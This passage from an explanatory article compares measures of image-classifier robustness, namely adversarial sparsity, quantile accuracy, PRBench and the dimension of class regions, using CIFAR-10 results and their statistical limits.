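| CutMix augmentation | 94.58 | 0.185 | 50.8 |
| Mixup augmentation | 93.75 | 0.157 | 71.1 |
| RICAP augmentation | 92.2 | 0.272 | 105 |

The four defences in the table change the picture before the model classifies it. JPEG compression saves the picture in a lossy format and reopens it, spatial smoothing evens out neighbouring pixels, and feature squeezing stores colours less precisely. The augmentation methods change only the training images. RICAP, for example, joins pieces of four pictures into one.

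Sparsity varied a lot from image to image. On the undefended network, the standard deviation was 0.144 in ℓ2 and 52.8 in ℓ∞. An average over 1,000 images, the number Olivier and Raj used, therefore has a margin of error of about 0.009 in ℓ2 and 3.3 in ℓ∞. That makes feature squeezing's ℓ∞ gain of 3.3 too small to take seriously, while JPEG compression's 24.1 and spatial smoothing's 20.9 are well outside the margin. (The paper's text gives these two gains as 20.9 and 18.7, which doesn't match its table.)

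Some defences withstand weak attacks but fail under strong ones. Olivier and Raj use sparsity to test whether such a defence removes some of the perturbations, which should raise its sparsity, or only masks gradients, which should leave its sparsity unchanged. They conclude that JPEG compression and spatial smoothing give real partial protection against ℓ∞ perturbations but none against ℓ2 perturbations.

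The ℓ∞ gains have two other possible explanations. One is that these defences lower clean accuracy, and the images that the network no longer classifies correctly may be the ones that were easiest to attack. If the 10.9% of images lost to JPEG compression all had a sparsity of zero, dropping them would raise the undefended network's average from 56.8 to 64.8 with no change on any other image. At most, this effect explains a third of JPEG compression's gain and about half of spatial smoothing's.

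The other possible explanation is that some gradient masking remained. Olivier and Raj replaced the defences' unusable gradients with approximations, as Athalye and colleagues did for thermometer encoding. An approximate gradient may be good enough when PGD can search everywhere but too crude when it can change only 60 values. ℓ2 sparsity didn't rise under the same approximations, which is some evidence against this explanation. Running the attack with more steps would be a better test.

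RICAP has the highest sparsity in both norms. In the linear approximation, its ℓ2 result corresponds to a minimal distance about 50% larger than the undefended network's. This would be real progress for a method that uses no attacks during training, although accuracy at the usual budget is still zero. But sparsity after ordinary training is a poor predictor of which augmentations help adversarial training. Olivier and Raj cite earlier work in which CutMix was the best augmentation to combine with adversarial training and RICAP the worst.

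A vision transformer with 97% clean accuracy had an ℓ2 sparsity of 0.183, practically the same as the undefended ResNet-18's 0.180. Olivier and Raj treat this as evidence against claims that transformers are naturally more robust.

### Sparsity at large budgets

As the budget grows, an undefended network's accuracy quickly drops to zero, but its sparsity falls slowly toward zero without reaching it. Olivier and Raj compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with an adversarially trained one at ℓ2 budgets large enough to reduce both networks' accuracy to almost zero. The adversarially trained network's sparsity was more than five times as high.

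This result clearly separates the networks at a budget where accuracy does not. The linear approximation predicts roughly the same result if the adversarially trained network's minimal distances are five times as large. In that case, the accuracy curves would show the same difference at smaller budgets, and an evaluator who already has them might learn little from sparsity.

The adversarially trained network's sparsity also had a small peak at 0.5, the budget used in its training. Actual robustness can't increase with the budget. Olivier and Raj suggest that training removed successful perturbations of size exactly 0.5 around some images but left smaller ones. Sparsity misses these because it counts only perturbations as large as the budget allows.

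### What can distort sparsity

Sparsity is a good estimate of how common successful perturbations are only if they have no preferred direction. If a share s of all ℓ∞ perturbations succeed and they are scattered evenly, the attacker needs about 1/s perturbations to choose from to find one that succeeds. Freeing m values gives 2ᵐ choices, so sparsity is about log₂(1/s). Removing 99% of the successful perturbations would then add log₂ 100, or about 6.6, to the sparsity. With n colour values and k successful perturbations, log₂(1/s) equals n − log₂ k. Olivier and Raj prove that if successful perturbations are scattered evenly, the expected sparsity is between (n − log₂ k)/4 and n − log₂ k + 1.6.

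They also give an example in which the assumption fails badly. Suppose a perturbation succeeds whenever it brightens one particular corner pixel. If the random start brightens that pixel, as it does half the time, no values need to be free. Otherwise the attacker has to wait until the evaluator frees it, which takes about 1,536 values on average for a CIFAR-10 image. The sparsity is therefore about 768, much higher than the 277 of the best network in their experiments, even though half of all perturbations fool this model.

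Comparing models by sparsity also means assuming that their successful regions are about the same size. Suppose two networks have the same number of successful regions around an image, but each region is a 1-degree cone on one network and a 5-degree cone on the other. Their sparsities can differ by at most about 4 degrees, or 0.07 radians. But in 3,072 dimensions, a 5-degree cone contains about 10²¹⁴⁵ times as many directions as a 1-degree cone. Olivier and Raj acknowledge that they assume the regions are similar and didn't measure their size.

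As with the minimal distance, the accuracy of measured sparsity depends on the strength of the attack. When PGD misses a successful perturbation inside a region, the search moves on to larger regions and overestimates the sparsity.

Averaging over vulnerable images alone can make a better model score lower. Suppose four images have sparsities of 50, 50, 250 and 250, for an average of 150. If better training makes the last two fully robust, they drop out of the average, which falls to 50. Olivier and Raj's results contain cases like this. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 47.19% robust accuracy in ℓ∞ and a sparsity of 277, while a much larger network had 65.83% and 202. This problem doesn't arise when two models both have 0% robust accuracy and get the same images right without an attack.

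One remedy is to give robust images the maximum sparsity, which is π in ℓ2 and the number of colour values in ℓ∞. Olivier and Raj considered this but didn't adopt it. This change would make one robust CIFAR-10 image count as much as 54 typical images on the undefended network in ℓ∞.

*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) objects that sparsity applies to only one budget, focuses on misclassified perturbations and takes too much computation to measure over a full range of budgets. Its alternative, adversarial hypervolume, averages a margin-based measure of the model's confidence over a range of budgets. This is easier to compute on large datasets, but comparing models with any margin-based measure requires accounting for their differences in scale. Measuring sparsity at many budgets is also feasible in some cases, since Olivier and Raj did so for their two ResNet-18 networks.

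### Probabilistic robustness

If the perturbations come from noise instead of an attacker, an evaluator can sample them directly. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, call an image robust if at most a share ρ of randomly drawn perturbations make the classifier wrong. They then report what they call quantile accuracy:

quantile accuracy at ρ = the share of test images on which at least 1 − ρ of the perturbations within the budget leave the answer correct

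This test uses only the model's predictions, so masked gradients can't affect it. But to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of perturbations fool the model on an image, an evaluator needs to sample about 300 perturbations without finding an error.

Requiring 99% of perturbations to fail is a much weaker condition than requiring all of them to fail. For a linear classifier, random noise moves an image only slightly towards the boundary, because its many small changes mostly cancel. If the image has 3,072 values and the ℓ2 budget is ε, 99% of perturbations move it less than 2.33ε/√3072 towards the boundary, or about 0.04ε. Quantile accuracy at 1% is then about the same as ordinary robust accuracy at a budget of ε/24. Robey and colleagues regard this gap as an advantage. They prove that, in a simple problem with two Gaussian classes, protecting against all perturbations reduces clean accuracy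 in high dimensions, while protecting against all but a fixed share of them hardly reduces it.

The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Their own training method draws random perturbations of each image and concentrates on those with the highest loss.

| Training | Clean | Under PGD | Quantile accuracy, ρ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 1.25 | 79.17 |
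| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82 | 0.71 | 88.55 |
| Adversarial training | 84.38 | 47.07 | 82.32 |
| TRADES | 80.42 | 48.54 | 78.65 |

The two networks with almost no accuracy under PGD differ by more than nine points in quantile accuracy, and the one with the higher quantile accuracy is slightly less accurate under attack. The network trained with TRADES withstands PGD on nearly half the images but has lower quantile accuracy than the one trained normally.

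Clean accuracy accounts for much of this order, because an image the network already gets wrong usually fails the noise test too. Dividing quantile accuracy by clean accuracy gives about 84% for ordinary training, 94% for Robey and colleagues' method, and 98% for both adversarially trained networks.

### PRBench

In *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built PRBench, a benchmark of 222 models that compares training methods by their resistance to both noise and attacks. They count only images that the model classifies correctly without noise. Robey and colleagues also count images that the model misclassifies without noise, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe as a possible inconsistency.

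Leaving out misclassified images has the same drawback as dividing by clean accuracy. A program that answers "cat" to every picture gets 100% this way but 10% under Robey and colleagues' count. Zhang and colleagues cite a paper that assigns misclassified images a robustness of zero, but that supports counting them as failures rather than leaving them out.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, in per cent. The noise columns give the average share of random ℓ∞ perturbations that leave the model's prediction correct, first at a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) and then at 0.12. Quantile accuracy uses the 0.03 budget.

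| Training | Clean | Under C&W attack | Noise, 0.03 | Noise, 0.12 | Quantile accuracy, ρ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 89.82 |
| On uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.02 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 94.9 |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.91 | 0.0 | 98.67 | 68.27 | 92.56 |
| Adversarial training | 83.83 | 49.18 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 98.01 |

At the usual budget, the undefended network gives the right answer on 97.64% of perturbations, and the adversarially trained network is only two points better. The average is therefore of very little use for distinguishing weak models at this budget. Quantile accuracy separates them better, with a spread of about five points between the three networks that fail under attack.

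Larger noise separates the networks much better. At a noise size of 0.12, the networks trained on noise score more than 20 points higher than the ordinary one, although an attack leaves all three with almost no accuracy. The type of noise used in the test hardly affects the ranking. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training and training on three kinds of noise, and the five networks ranked in the same order at 0.12 under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise.

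This is useful for someone worried about a bad camera sensor, but it's weak evidence about attacks, because a network can perform well under noise even if every image has a successful perturbation very close to it. Adversarial training improved resistance to noise almost everywhere in PRBench, while training on noise barely improved resistance to strong attacks. Robey and colleagues' method looks like an exception under 20-step PGD, where the network in the table kept 33.45% accuracy. But the C&W attack reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, so the gradients PGD used were probably misleading.

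### The dimension of class regions

Salvatore and colleagues, who found lower robust accuracy in networks whose class regions extend in more directions, estimated the dimension of each region with the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the sampled images along one independent direction. The ratio is 100 if the variance is equal in 100 directions and zero in all others, and close to 1 if most of the variance is in one direction.

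*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) uses an earlier method that is more like adversarial sparsity. The method searches a random flat slice through the space of images, adding dimensions to the slice until it reliably finds an image that the network assigns to the chosen class with 50% probability. If the region of such images extends in nearly every direction, a slice with few dimensions is enough to meet it. If the search needs a slice of 12 dimensions in a space of 3,072, the region has about 3,060.

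Two models with zero robust accuracy could in principle have class regions of different dimensions, but Salvatore and colleagues' March 2026 study doesn't show whether they do. Only one of its 18 CIFAR-10 networks had 0% robust accuracy, and the researchers left out networks with gradient masking because sampling their regions would have taken much more computing time. They also measured an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 0% robust accuracy, whose regions had more than 130,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions. This number can't be compared with the 3,060 for CIFAR-10 because ImageNet images are much larger.

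Their experiment with CLIP comes closest to a comparison. They limited undefended CLIP to pictures of CIFAR-10's size and found about 2,650 dimensions for both cats and trucks, noticeably fewer than 3,060. However, they defined CLIP's regions by how closely a picture matches a written description rather than by a class probability above 0.9, so the difference could come entirely from the definition.

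Weak models may also have values too close to the maximum to be told apart. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs and 1,397 for dogs. Its frog region was almost as large as the average region of the network with 0% robust accuracy, so a comparison based on frogs alone would barely distinguish the two networks. Averaging over all ten classes helps, but someone would still have to measure several undefended networks and check whether those with smaller regions also have larger minimal distances.
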